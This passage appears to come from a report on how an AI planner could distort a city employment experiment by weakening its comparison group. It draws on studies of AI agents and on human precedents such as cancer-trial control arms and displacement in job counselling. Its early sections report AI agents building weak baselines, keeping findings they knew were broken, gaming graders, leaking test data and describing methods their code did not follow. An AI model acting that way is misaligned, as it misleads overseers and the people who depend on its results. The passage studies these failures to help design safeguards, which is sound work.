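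Among the studies cited here, this case comes closest to an agent making the comparison worse. The agent deprived the baseline of information, much as a planner might deprive an office of advisers. This may have been an innocent mistake. The complex method was of a type that can remember earlier inputs, so the agent may have assumed that the method did not need to be given past values, overlooking that it could not remember values it had never received.

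In another run, an agent reported that a simple model for forecasting heating and cooling demand beat a neural network by 22.4%, but the neural network had barely learned anything. In its own review, the agent called the baseline "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "uninterpretable". It still left the 22.4% in the opening summary, although it could have retrained the network with a one-line change.

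A chemistry run had a similar problem with its control. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, reported that its model favoured one mirror-image form of a molecule while the control showed exactly zero preference. The agent noted in its own review that its sampling setup would have produced that zero whatever the chemistry. The agent kept the contrast as its main result, and the automated scorer gave it full marks.

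The run closest to public policy compared private buyers with cooperatives in a simulation of 400 farmers. The agent gave private buyers a payment reliability of 0.72 and cooperatives 0.9, and set a wider gap in contract stability. These assumptions ensured that the cooperatives came out as more inclusive. The agent again acknowledged the problem in its review.

### Carelessness or gaming

A weak baseline should count as gaming only if it improves something the agent was trying to maximise. In 70 of the 100 tasks, the agent had no running score to measure its progress. In the other 30, the target was a published result or a fixed metric, which a poor baseline in the agent's own report would not change. So most of the 374 cases look more like carelessness, or a bias towards tidy positive findings, than like an agent exploiting a score. A careless agent should sometimes make mistakes that count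 against its own method, but the counts do not separate the baselines that made the agent's method look better from those that did not, so they do not settle the question.

Some agents did game the evaluation outright when they had a score to maximise. In 81 runs, about a tenth of the total, the judge found agents fitting their work to the grader, leaking test data or picking out favourable results. One agent queried the scoring service 128 times to find the setting that scored best on data it was supposed to treat as unseen.

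The difference between carelessness and gaming matters to a city mainly because they need different remedies. Changing the planner's reward might stop it from gaming the comparison, but would do little to fix a planner that never checks whether the comparison is fair.

A city also cannot assume that a planner will correct a flaw it has noticed. In 660 of the 800 runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and delivered the work without fixing it. In 577 runs, the code did not follow the method the agent claimed to have used. If a planner reported that the comparison offices had received their usual services, the city would therefore need to check the rosters.

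### Telling an agent not to take the shortcut

The simplest safeguard would be an instruction to leave the comparison group alone. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar instruction on a different temptation. The researchers gave seven AI agents prediction tasks with artificial data and asked for the best possible score on a public test. Each task contained an optional shortcut that raised the public score but failed on a hidden test. Prasad and colleagues call using the shortcut reward hacking, a general term for raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

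Each agent did 180 runs. In half of them, the instructions included a rule that warned against several kinds of shortcut, including the ones in the tasks. Two AI judges classified 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking. The rate was 60.2% without the rule and 54.0% with it.

Most of that small improvement came from one model, GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Four of the seven models showed no significant change, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Asking agents to assess each experiment's validity as they logged it made no difference either: the rate was 56.3% when they did and 55.6% when they did not.

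The 57.1% is not a rate of deliberate cheating, because the judges also counted runs in which ordinary attempts to improve the score had settled on the shortcut, and half the agents' instructions said nothing about avoiding it. But Prasad and colleagues found that, for six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the runs that both judges had classed as reward hacking showed some recognition of the shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned the shortcut's validity in about a third of such runs and submitted the result anyway.

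In two of the three types of task, agents could exploit the shortcut through what looked like normal modelling, for example by memorising each user's average result when the same users appeared in the test. They did so in 82.5% and 72.5% of runs. In the third, the data were pure noise, so agents could score highly only by fitting the test answers themselves, which the instructions always forbade. They did this in 16.3% of runs. The tasks differ in other respects, and the judges agreed least about the third, but the gap suggests that agents are much more willing to take a shortcut that looks like ordinary work than one that breaks an explicit rule. This matters for the planner because moving an adviser from one office to another looks like ordinary scheduling.

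Specific prohibitions may work better than general warnings, though the evidence is thin. In a small preliminary trial with a different task, Prasad and colleagues removed four rules that each forbade a particular form of cheating. The agent cheated in four of five runs without the rules and in none of four with them. A city might protect its comparison group better with "no comparison office may fall below six advisers" than with "do not disadvantage the comparison group", but none of these studies tested anything like that.

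### Agents that make the comparison stronger

AI agents can also build better comparisons than people do. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 36 prediction tasks from studies that had each proposed a new deep learning method in a leading scientific journal. They asked Claude Opus 5 to build a reasonable baseline for each task, with no pretrained models and 30 minutes of computing time per attempt.

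They measured how much of the published method's advantage the baseline could match:

baseline strength = (baseline's score − trivial score) / (published method's score − trivial score)

The trivial score comes from a rule such as always guessing the most common answer. If guessing gets 50% right, the published method 90% and the new baseline 88%, the baseline gains 38 of the 40 points between guessing and the published method, so its strength is 95%. Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5%, and on 12 of them the typical baseline matched or beat the published method.

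The baselines were not always simple, since 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used software for building neural networks. The agent could often see the published score, and it may have seen some of the papers or data in training. It recovered less than half of the advantage on six tasks. But it had no access to the test answers, so it could not have produced these scores by copying them.

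NVIDIA's agents similarly raised the standard of comparison. Lin and colleagues rewarded them for making the reference program faster, screened out the exploits, and kept the fastest valid version of each program as the baseline for later entrants to beat. The agents also produced 589 exploits in the same project.

Agents built strong comparisons when assigned to do so, but often built weak ones when they had their own finding to present. The studies used different models and tasks, so they do not prove that the assignment caused the difference. They suggest, however, that a city could use one AI system to look for weaknesses in a comparison that another controls, provided the checker gains nothing from a large measured effect.

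### From code to public services

Exploit rates measured on one set of tasks do not carry over to other settings. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a set of multi-step tasks in which agents could skip checks or tamper with the evaluation, produced exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the 0% rate, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a rate of 69.4% on the tasks that Prasad and colleagues designed. The models differ, but so do the opportunities to cheat and the definitions of an exploit. An AI planner in a city would face other opportunities.

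Public services have some protection because a planner gets few attempts and slow feedback. NVIDIA's agents made about 4,000 submissions and could quickly find out how each had scored. A planner that revises its rosters weekly makes 26 revisions in half a year, and the share of clients in work after six months is known too late to guide most of them. That should slow down a system that learns to exploit its score by trial and error, as the model in CUDA-L1 did. It would not protect against a system that can work out the shortcut from the rules, and the agents that Prasad and colleagues tested recognised theirs without special training.

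Neglecting a job-support office also does more harm than fooling a timer. Advisers object to being moved, and clients notice when they wait three weeks for an appointment. An AI system might be more reluctant to harm people than to game a benchmark, but these tasks put nobody at risk, so they don't show whether it would be. And visible signs of a problem help only if someone with authority looks in the right place. The agent that withheld inputs from its baseline documented this in its code, and the one with the broken neural network described the fault in its own review, but someone who read only their headline results would have missed both.

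The city is worse off than the researchers in other respects. Li and colleagues could repair the timer and rerun every program, and Prasad and colleagues had a hidden test on which the shortcuts failed. The city cannot rerun six months of job support with the advisers restored. If the planner has degraded the comparison group, the city can only use the outside districts to estimate what the undamaged result would have been.

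The planner also controls the comparison while the experiment is running, the one form of access that the coding agents mostly lacked. None of the studies cited here gave an agent a live comparison group that it could neglect for a higher score. Before any real office depends on the answer, a developer could run that test in a simulated city where the agent can move advisers and is rewarded for the measured effect.

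## List the ways usual services could be run down or changed

The planner could weaken the comparison group by moving advisers, defining usual services badly from the start, or changing those services halfway through. The evidence for each would be in different records, so an evaluator who suspects weakening needs to know which records to check.

| Route | What it might look like in the city | Where it leaves a trace |
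|---|---|---|
| Choosing a poor version of usual services | The experiment's written plan gives comparison clients one interview a month, though most offices already offered two | The plan, set beside what the offices did before the experiment |
| Unequal supporting care | A coached client who misses an appointment gets a phone call, while a comparison client loses the slot | The rules for missed appointments, travel costs and childcare in each group |
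| Moving effort and money to the tested sites | Experienced advisers and spare funds go to the coaching districts | Rosters and budgets for each district |
| Changing usual services midway | The comparison offices switch to a new booking system in the third month | A dated log of changes |
| Discouraging the comparison group | A letter tells clients that the city did not choose their district for extra help | The letters, and attendance in the weeks after they went out |

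The precedents come from drug trials, Chinese local governments, a social media platform and field experiments. People made the decisions in every case, and in most cases nobody has shown that anyone meant to distort the comparison.

### Choosing a poor version of usual services

Before an experiment starts, somebody has to write down what the comparison group will receive. If the planner does this, it can pick the version of usual services that the new policy can most easily beat. The comparison offices could then deliver everything in the plan, and an inspector who checked them against it would find nothing wrong.

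Cancer research offers the best precedent. A company that tests a new drug often has a say in what the control arm gets, and published guidelines record what doctors should have been prescribing at the time. Hilal and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Control Arm Quality in Randomized Clinical Trials*, used such guidelines to check the trials behind cancer drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between January 2013 and July 2018. For each trial, they worked out the standard treatment as it stood a year before the first patient enrolled. Of 95 approvals based on randomised trials, 16 (17%) relied on a trial with a suboptimal control arm. (Early reports, such as The ASCO Post's *Control Arm Quality in Randomized Oncology Trials Leading to FDA Approval*, give the total as 96, which a correction later changed.)

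In 11 of the 16 trials, control patients received a drug already known to be worse than an available alternative, or the trial rules barred them from receiving a drug combination. Four trials let doctors choose the control treatment but excluded a recommended option. The last trial gave patients a treatment they had already had, although repeating it was known not to help.

The practice also occurs in China. In *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials* (2023), Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked 453 late-stage cancer trials that Chinese ethics boards approved between 2016 and 2021, and judged the control suboptimal in 60 of them (13.2%). In one breast cancer trial, control patients received a placebo and a standard chemotherapy drug, although the Chinese guideline preferred a drug that targets HER2, the protein that marks that type of tumour. Planned enrolment in the 60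 trials was 18,610 people in China, all of whom risked getting the weaker treatment. Zhang and colleagues were fairly lenient, since they accepted another 24 trials whose control was approved in the US or supported by American or later Chinese guidelines.

A weak control should make a new drug look better, but this is hard to confirm from published results. Zhang and colleagues found results for 105 of their trials. All 12 with a suboptimal control succeeded on their main measure, compared with 78 of the other 93 (84%). With only 12 trials in one group, this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.208).

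*Analysis of the adequacy of control arms in oncology randomised clinical trials* (Rossi, Aimar and colleagues, 2023) examined 387 trials published in leading cancer journals between 2017 and 2021 and found 43 suboptimal control arms. Of these, 24 were suboptimal from the start. The other 19 began with the best available treatment, but it was surpassed while the trial was still recruiting.

| Share of trials with a control arm that was | Industry sponsor | Academic sponsor | Positive result | No positive result |
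|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor from the start | 9.3% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| Outdated during recruitment | 7.9% | 0.6% | 7.6% | 1.7% |

The gaps between sponsors are too large to attribute to chance. The gap between results is also too large to attribute to chance for outdated controls, but not for controls that were poor from the start (p = 0.09). These gaps don't prove that weak controls produced the positive results. Companies may also test more promising drugs than universities do. Industry trials would then have both more successes and more weak controls without one causing the other.

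Outdated controls are especially relevant to a city because a planner could create them while appearing to follow good scientific practice. Suppose every job-support office was going to start sending text reminders in March, but the planner stops the comparison offices from doing so "to keep conditions constant". The comparison group then gets last year's services instead of the improved ones it would otherwise have received.

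*The use of appropriate, inappropriate and no comparators in efficacy trials*, a newer audit, covers European drug approvals for all kinds of disease. Of the 32 new uses approved in 2011–2012, companies had tested 25 (78%) against an appropriate comparator in at least one group of patients. In 2023–2024, they had done so for 14 of 36 (39%). The clearest change behind this fall was a rise in trials with no comparison group. Inappropriate comparators also became more common, but the increase could be due to chance.

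A control group can be poor even when its description suggests that patients got whatever treatment their doctors thought best. Many cancer trials give control patients a treatment of the "physician's choice". In *Qualitative assessment of the control arm in oncology randomized clinical trials*, Timothée Olivier (2024) describes his review, with two colleagues, of 92 trials that used this kind of phrase. In 85% of them, doctors had to choose from a restricted list. In one of these, the ASCENT trial of the breast cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan, doctors could not choose platinum drugs or anthracyclines, although 31% of control patients had never had a platinum drug and 17% had never had an anthracycline.

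In the same way, a plan might promise that comparison offices will provide "whatever support the adviser considers suitable" after the planner has removed training vouchers from the options advisers can offer. An evaluator would have to see the list of options. Job support also lacks the detailed, dated guidelines that made the cancer audits possible, so the evaluator would need a record of what the offices offered before anyone planned the experiment.

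### Unequal supporting care

Two groups can each receive an adequate main service but unequal support in benefiting from it. Chemotherapy, for example, can lower a patient's white blood cell count until infections become dangerous. The doctor can reduce the dose, which may weaken the treatment, or maintain it and prescribe a growth factor, a drug that helps the body make more white cells. If the trial's rules favour lower doses in the control arm and growth factors in the new drug's arm, the new drug gains an advantage unrelated to its own quality.

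The ASCENT protocol had rules of this kind. It did not advise a lower dose when a patient on the new drug first developed a severe fever with a low white cell count. Control patients with the same problem had their dose cut, and the protocol did not require doctors to give them growth factors.

Olivier and the same two colleagues then looked for such rules in 62 trials that compared cancer drugs head to head and led to FDA approval between 2009 and 2021. The rules were unequal in 40 trials, favouring the new drug in 34 (55%) and the control in 6 (10%). Of the 34, half had unequal rules about changing doses, 41% had unequal rules about growth factors and 9% had both, as MDedge's *Are head-to-head cancer drug trials rigged?* reports.

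An evaluator can learn more from the direction of the imbalances than from how common they are. Careless drafting should favour the control about as often as the new drug. If each of the 40 imbalances had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as lopsided as 34 to 6 would occur less than once in 100,000 tries. That figure overstates the certainty, because companies copy one another's protocols and the trials are therefore not fully independent, but the split is still hard to explain by carelessness alone. Olivier told MDedge that his explanation is that companies design trials to give a new drug the best chance of a large win.

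The review does not show how much the rules mattered, since nobody reran the trials with equal rules. Two drugs with different side effects may also sometimes need different rules.

An evaluator could check the planner's rules in the same way, by counting how many favour each group. A single rule that favours coached clients may be justified. But if the planner wrote 20 rules and 18 of them favour coached clients, it should have to explain those 18 together.

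People who run a trial can also treat the groups differently even when no rule requires it. Haslam, Olivier and colleagues (2022), in *Duration of treatment in oncology clinical trials*, asked whether doctors keep patients on a drug for less time once it becomes the control for a newer one. When sorafenib was the new drug for liver cancer, patients typically took it for 5.3 months. In two later trials, where it was the control, they typically took it for 3.7 and 2.8 months.

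Across all 23 comparisons, though, treatment was shorter in 11 and longer in 12, which is about what chance would produce. Haslam and colleagues conclude that there is a bias towards newer drugs because the median duration fell from 6.0 to 4.9 months. But they had to estimate some of the durations and could not test whether the difference was statistically significant, so the evidence for a general pattern is weak.

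Their suggested explanations are still useful because most require no bad intent. Enthusiasm for a drug fades. Better follow-up treatments become available, so doctors persist less with the first. Some trials let control patients switch to the new drug once their disease gets worse, which gives doctors a reason to declare that it has worsened early. Company staff may also encourage everyone to hope for a positive result. Similarly, an adviser who has heard that coaching is the future might give up a little sooner on a client who cannot have it.

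Care can also become unequal after the tested treatment ends. *Postrecurrence Treatment in Neoadjuvant or Adjuvant FDA Registration Trials*, a systematic review, covers trials of drugs that were given around the time of cancer surgery and approved between 2018 and 2023. In most of the trials, the researchers either did not report what patients received when their cancer returned or reported care below the best available. In the lung cancer trial ADAURA, only 38.5% of the patients whose cancer returned received osimertinib, which was already the standard treatment at that stage. If control patients get poor care after a relapse, early treatment with the new drug may appear to save lives that proper later treatment would also have saved. The same problem could arise in the city's experiment if comparison clients who are still out of work when their first course of support ends get poor support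 afterwards.

### Moving effort and money to the tested sites

China's central government usually tries out a policy in a few places before deciding whether to adopt it nationwide. Local leaders have good reason to want these trials to succeed. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) found that taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22.3% increase in a local politician's chance of promotion, but found no such increase for failed experiments.

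Wang and Yang used 19,812 government documents to trace 633 experiments between 1980 and 2020. To find out whether test sites received extra money, they sorted county spending into six domains, such as infrastructure and agriculture, and matched each experiment to one of them. They then estimated

domain's share of county spending = *α* × (number of experiments in that domain) + county-year effect + domain-year effect + county-domain effect + error

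The county-year effect accounts for a county having a rich or poor year overall. The domain-year effect accounts for national shifts, such as a general rise in farm spending, and the county-domain effect accounts for a county's long-standing priorities. *α* measures any remaining extra spending associated with an experiment.

Each additional experiment raised the domain's share of the county's budget by about 2% and the amount spent in the domain by about 5%. The increase was larger where local leaders had more to gain from promotion. When a policy was later adopted nationwide, Wang and Yang found no similar increase in places that had not been test sites, so those places got the policy without the extra money the test sites had received.

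Effort is harder to measure than money. Wang and Yang compared the wording of each local government's plan with that of plans from places that had joined the same experiment earlier. Leaders with stronger career incentives carried out the policy more distinctively. This may reflect hard work or only a wish to be noticed, so the spending figures are stronger evidence. In the journal version, Wang and Yang (2025) conclude that the extra effort was excessive and that governments did not repeat it during the national rollout.

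The central government did not fully allow for any of this. Wang and Yang found that it was more likely to adopt a policy nationally if test sites had received unexpected income from land during the trial, even though such income does not show whether the policy works.

This evidence shows that test sites were favoured, but not that anyone neglected the comparison sites. The test sites were not chosen at random, and in about 80% of the experiments they were richer on average than the places left out. A county leader in China has no authority over a neighbouring county's budget. The AI planner has authority over both groups of districts, so it can take the extra advisers for its coaching districts from the comparison districts.

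The failure at national rollout would also be worse in the city. Once every district has coaching, there are no comparison offices left to borrow advisers from, so nobody can reproduce the part of the measured effect that came from extra staff. To detect this, an evaluator needs adviser numbers for each district from before and during the experiment, because the citywide total stays the same when advisers move between offices.

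### Changing usual services midway

The clearest example of a control that changed during an experiment comes from Facebook. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the US presidential election, Guess and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of users a feed with the newest posts first. The control group kept the ordinary feed, chosen by Facebook's algorithm. Meta owned the algorithm and could change it at any time, just as the planner could change the usual services its own control group receives.

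Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. They concluded that social media algorithms may not be the root cause of problems such as rising political polarisation.

They did not report that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment. Meta called these "break-glass" measures and designed them to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated the measures' effect from separate Meta data on how often users viewed links to news sites. The share of views that went to untrustworthy sites was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 than in the surrounding months. Bagchi and colleagues therefore think the temporary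 changes may account for a considerable part of the 40.9%.

The period of lower exposure covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the algorithm cut untrustworthy content by an extra 24% on those days only, the amount it showed averaged about 13% below its ordinary level over the whole experiment. By a rough calculation, the ordinary algorithm would then have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 40.9% less.

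The true figure could be quite different. Guess and colleagues counted a post as untrustworthy if its author had at least two reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news sites. The flow of election misinformation was also changing. The public still does not know exactly when Meta made most of the changes or what each one did.

Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their original article that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that this does not deal with the problem, because the control changed during the experiment. Users would have seen the emergency feed that autumn even without the experiment, so the study may be a fair comparison for those three months. But a reader who takes the study to describe Facebook's algorithm in ordinary times will probably think too well of the algorithm.

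The changes also improved the control, at least by this measure, whereas a planner rewarded for a large measured effect would benefit from a worse control. The control was Meta's own algorithm, so the improvement made it look better relative to the chronological alternative. Nobody has shown that Meta made the changes for this reason, and the election is enough to explain them. Bagchi and colleagues worry that a platform could do the same thing deliberately if it knew that researchers were studying it.

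Guess and colleagues registered their experiment in advance, but this did not help because platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. In the city, the planner could change the comparison offices' booking system in the third month even if the published design were flawless. If nobody keeps a dated log of such changes outside the planner's control, an evaluator may see the comparison group's results fall without being able to tell what changed.

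### Discouraging the comparison group

People in the comparison group may also change their behaviour because they know that others are getting something better. In 1979 the psychologists Cook and Campbell called one form of this "resentful demoralisation". Workers who feel passed over may produce less, and students may lose heart. Teachers in comparison schools may instead work harder to show that they are as good as those in the programme. Economists often call either kind of change a "John Henry effect", after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill.

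In *Assignment Procedure Biases in Randomised Policy Experiments*, Aldashev, Kirchsteiger and Sebald (2015) model how the method of assignment can cause discouragement. Each person chooses an effort, *e*, between 0 and 1. Success equals *p* × *e*, where *p* is 1 for people in the treatment group and ½ for everyone else, and effort lowers the person's utility by *e*². Someone who cares only about the result maximises *pe* − *e*² and so chooses *e* = *p*/2. Effort is then 0.50 with the treatment and 0.25 without it, so the true effect of the treatment on effort is 0.25.

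People in the model also respond to how they think the experimenter has treated them. Let *m* be the payoff a person thinks the experimenter intended for them, minus a neutral payoff. The neutral payoff lies between what a person hand-picked for the treatment would get and what a person hand-picked for the control group would get. Someone who feels well treated wants the programme to succeed and tries harder, while someone who feels slighted tries less. The best effort becomes

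*e* = (*p*/2)(1 + *m*)

If the experimenter assigns people in private, those in the control group believe that someone chose to leave them out, so their *m* is negative. Those in the treatment group feel favoured, so theirs is positive. With a public lottery, nobody thinks that the experimenter intended more for one person than for another, and *m* is the same for everyone. Solving the equations with half the people treated, and with each person judging their chances accurately, gives these results:

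| How people enter the groups | Effort in the treatment group | Effort in the control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is treated, or no one is | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Private assignment | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Public lottery | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Private assignment overstates the treatment's effect by more than a quarter. Aldashev and colleagues prove that it overstates the effect whatever share of people receive the treatment. Even a fair draw has the same result if it is held in secret and people don't trust it.

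The public lottery leaves an error too small to show in the table, but it does not remove the bias in general. If most people think they deserve the treatment more than others do, an even chance feels like an insult, so *m* is negative for everyone. Both groups try less, but the treatment group's effort falls further because it started higher, and the experiment understates the effect. The model also assumes that people do not blame the experimenter for losing a public draw. If they do, a public lottery is no better than a private one.

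If advisers in the comparison districts compete by working harder to prove they don't need coaching, the measured effect shrinks. A planner rewarded for a larger effect has no reason to encourage this, so the model does not predict it.

The most telling field case that Aldashev and colleagues collect is a seed experiment in rural Tanzania. Farmers in one part of the experiment knew whether they had received improved or traditional seeds, and farmers in the other part did not. Those who did not know harvested about as much from either kind as the farmers who knew they had improved seeds. Only the farmers who knew they had traditional seeds did much worse. Comparing only the farmers who knew would have made the improved seeds look very successful, but most of the difference apparently came from farmers putting less work into seeds they thought inferior. This is close to the case in the first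 section where a useless coaching scheme appears to work because the comparison group has declined. Resentment may not have been the cause, since farmers might sensibly put less effort into seeds from which they expect less.

Two American cases involving public services provide weaker evidence. In Birmingham, Alabama, researchers offered some homeless drug users better and more frequent treatment than others. Cocaine relapse rose by 11% among clients who received the usual care, and the researchers warned that demoralisation might explain it. In Baltimore, a year of tutoring and job-search training raised young welfare recipients' earnings by 16% but did not reduce their welfare claims. Although other explanations are possible, Aldashev and colleagues infer that some people in the control group stayed on welfare longer because they had missed out on the training.

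A planner that writes to clients on the city's behalf could discourage the comparison group without changing the staffing at any office. It might say that the winning districts "qualified" for coaching, or publish the winners without explaining that they were drawn by lot. Clients may not resent software the way they would resent an official, but they could still blame the city for using it. The planner's messages would show how it described the draw to each group. If attendance at the comparison offices drops just after an announcement, while staffing and waiting times stay the same, discouragement is a more likely explanation than neglect.

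## Trace the effects that pass between the groups

A comparison group's results can worsen even if its offices keep all their advisers and offer the same services. Coached clients compete with comparison clients for some of the same vacancies, and the planner may use one predictive model for clients in all 40 districts. What the planner does for the treatment group can therefore affect the comparison group through the job market or shared data, and the comparison offices' rosters will not show it.

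The best evidence on displacement comes from large field experiments that people ran in France and Colombia. For shared data, it comes from mathematical models, simulations and a test on an online platform.

### Why the direction of a spillover matters

Spillovers that harm the comparison group inflate the measured effect and those that help it shrink the effect, so a planner can make a program look better by blocking only the helpful ones. Suppose the coaching adds 2 points, while the comparison group loses 1 point because coached people take some of the vacancies and gains 1 point by borrowing coaching methods. The two spillovers cancel out, and the city measures the true effect of 2 points.

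Now the planner forbids coaching staff to share their materials. This removes only the helpful spillover, so the measured effect rises to 3. An evaluator would probably welcome the rule, since it is sensible for any trial. If the planner had instead let the advisers talk and stopped coached clients from applying for jobs in the comparison districts, the measured effect would have fallen to 1. A planner rewarded for the measured effect therefore does better under the first rule.

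An evaluator can find gaps by listing every way the groups could affect each other and checking which ones the plan doesn't cover. Reviewing the plan one rule at a time would miss these gaps. If the plan bans shared training sessions, leaflets and staff visits but has no rule about vacancies, the planner should have to explain why.

### A scheme that creates no jobs

Suppose the coaching creates no jobs but teaches clients to apply faster, so they fill vacancies that clients in the comparison districts would otherwise have filled. The share of clients who find work rises from 40% to 41% in the treatment group and falls from 40% to 39% in the comparison group. With 1,000 clients in each district, 200 more people find work in the treatment districts and 200 fewer in the comparison districts.

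The measured effect is 2 points because each moved job counts twice, once as a gain for the coached group and once as a loss for the control group. If the city then coaches everyone, there are no uncoached clients left to take jobs from, so the job-finding rate returns to 40% and the effect of full rollout is 0.

To decide on a rollout, the city needs to know the average outcome if every district has the scheme, minus the average if none does. Even an accurate estimate of the coached clients' gain would mislead the city, because they gain 1 point only while other districts don't have the scheme.

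A planner that chooses which policy to test could exploit this without interfering with any comparison office. Suppose another scheme persuaded employers to create new jobs, raising the treatment group to 41.5% and leaving the comparison group at 40%. Its measured effect would be 1.5 points, all of which would remain at full rollout. A planner rewarded for the measured effect would still prefer the scheme that only moves jobs.

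### Job counselling in France

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial that tested for this kind of displacement and closely resembles the imaginary city's. From September 2007, the French government paid private agencies to counsel graduates under 30 who had been looking for work for at least six months. Each client got a dedicated caseworker and was supposed to have a weekly meeting. According to slides Crépon and colleagues presented in 2012, each caseworker had 30 clients instead of the usual 120.

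An agency could earn up to €2,100 per client, and it received three-quarters of that only if the client found a job lasting at least six months and stayed in work. It earned the same amount whether the client filled a new job or one that another graduate would have got.

The trial covered 235 local job markets. In some of them nobody received an offer of counselling, and in most of the others only some eligible graduates did. Crépon and colleagues could therefore compare graduates without an offer in areas where others received one with graduates in areas where nobody did. The table shows the results after eight months for people who were not in work at the start.

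| Comparison | Difference in the share with a long-term job |
|---|---|
| Graduates with an offer, against graduates without one in the same areas | +2.5 points |
| Graduates without an offer in those areas, against graduates in areas with no counselling | −2.1 points |
| Graduates with an offer, against graduates in areas with no counselling | +0.4 points |

An ordinary trial would have produced only the first row. Most of that difference came from losses among people without an offer, and the remaining gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Crépon and colleagues warn that, at the extreme, an evaluator could judge a policy successful when it only harmed the control group.

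The result looks even worse in terms of jobs. A comparison with their neighbours suggests that counselling found long-term jobs for 57 of every 1,000 people who enrolled, but a comparison with the untouched areas reduces that to 36. For every 1,000 people who enrolled, the same areas had about 2,300 who did not, and an estimated 48 of them missed out on a job. The net result is a loss of 12 jobs, though the margin of error easily includes zero. An extra €100,000 would seem to put 9.7 more people in work if displacement is ignored, but there is no net gain once it is counted. The gains had also disappeared within a year.

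This evidence is weaker than the figures make it look. The 2.1-point loss is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Crépon and colleagues found clear signs of displacement among men but not women, and could not firmly explain the difference. They also report that earlier studies disagree. An evaluation of a British programme for unemployed young people found no significant harm to others, while a Danish trial found hints of substantial harm.

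Theory gives some idea of when to expect it. In the model that Crépon and colleagues use, a job seeker's chances depend on

*θ* = vacancies ÷ total search effort

An uncounselled person finds work at a rate *f*(*θ*), which rises with *θ*, the number of vacancies per unit of search effort. Counselling makes a person's search *e* times as effective, so a counselled person finds work at the rate *e* × *f*(*θ*). It also adds to the total search effort. If firms open enough new vacancies to keep *θ* steady, nobody loses. But in the short run a firm has only so many managers and machines, so each extra worker is worth less to it than the last. Firms then open too few vacancies, *θ* falls, and both groups' rates fall with it. The ratio between the rates remains *e*, so comparing the groups within one job market cannot reveal the fall.

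The model predicts more displacement when jobs are scarce, and the French data fit this prediction. In high-unemployment areas after the 2008 recession began, people without an offer were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a long-term job than people in untouched areas. Elsewhere, Crépon and colleagues found no significant displacement. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, highlights the high-unemployment result in its summary of the study.

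The apparent benefit of enrolling was also larger in the weak markets, at 14.5 points compared with 3.6 in the rest. A planner that decides where and when to run a test could therefore get a larger measured effect by choosing a place with few vacancies, where more of the effect comes at other people's expense.

### Policing in Bogotá

A policy can also push harm onto other people. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which Bogotá chose streets at random from a pool of 1,919, most of them with high crime. For eight months in 2016, police patrolled 756 of these streets for an extra 77 minutes a day, on top of the usual 92. The city also sent crews to clear rubbish and mend lights on 201 streets, including some that got the extra patrols.

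Bogotá hired no additional officers, so the extra patrol time came from other streets. But each patrol area had about 130 streets, and at most two received extra patrols. The others lost only about a minute a day each, so reduced policing probably doesn't explain any rise in crime there.

To look for displacement, Blattman and colleagues sorted the untreated streets by distance from the nearest treated one: under 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, or further. They estimated that the two policies together prevented about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, but that reported crime across the city rose by about 800, or 2%. Neither figure is statistically significant. In the published version (Blattman et al., 2021), they conclude that they can rule out a fall of more than 2% in total crime.

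Property crime accounted for the increase, rising by an estimated 990 reports while violent crime fell by 177. The difference between the two is statistically significant. One plausible reason is that a thief who sees a patrol can try another street, whereas a fight that police prevent may not happen elsewhere.

Most of the displaced crime appears to have moved to streets outside the experiment. Nearly 78,000 of these streets lay within 250 metres of an experimental street. Extra crime there doesn't change the measured effect, because those streets are in neither group. The comparison could therefore be accurate and still miss most of the harm. The French trial could have missed harm in a similar way, because Crépon and colleagues had no data on less educated job seekers who might have lost out to the graduates.

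Displacement is also easy to miss when it is spread over many places. In Bogotá, the effect on any one street was tiny and mattered only when added up across tens of thousands of streets. Half of earlier studies of this kind of policing had fewer than 30 high-crime places in each group, so many could not have detected an effect that small. Blattman and colleagues nearly missed it too, because they had decided in advance to ignore spillovers that fell short of a set level of statistical significance, and theirs only just reached it. They later called the rule too permissive, since it could have led them to ignore a spillover large enough to outweigh the direct benefits.

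### When one model learns from both groups

A planner that learns from data can link the two groups even if their clients never compete. Suppose it suggests vacancies using a model that it retrains every week on who got hired. If the training data come from both groups, the coaching changes what the model suggests to comparison clients.

Online platforms already have this problem when they test a new recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos or posts that people see. The old and new algorithms serve different users during the test, but both learn from the same pool of data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

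A simplified version of their model shows which way the bias runs. Let *d* be the new algorithm's direct advantage. Let *q*<sub>new</sub> be what users gain when all the training data come from the new algorithm, and *q*<sub>old</sub> what they gain when all the data come from the old one. If the platform switches everyone, then

true effect = *d* + *q*<sub>new</sub> − *q*<sub>old</sub>

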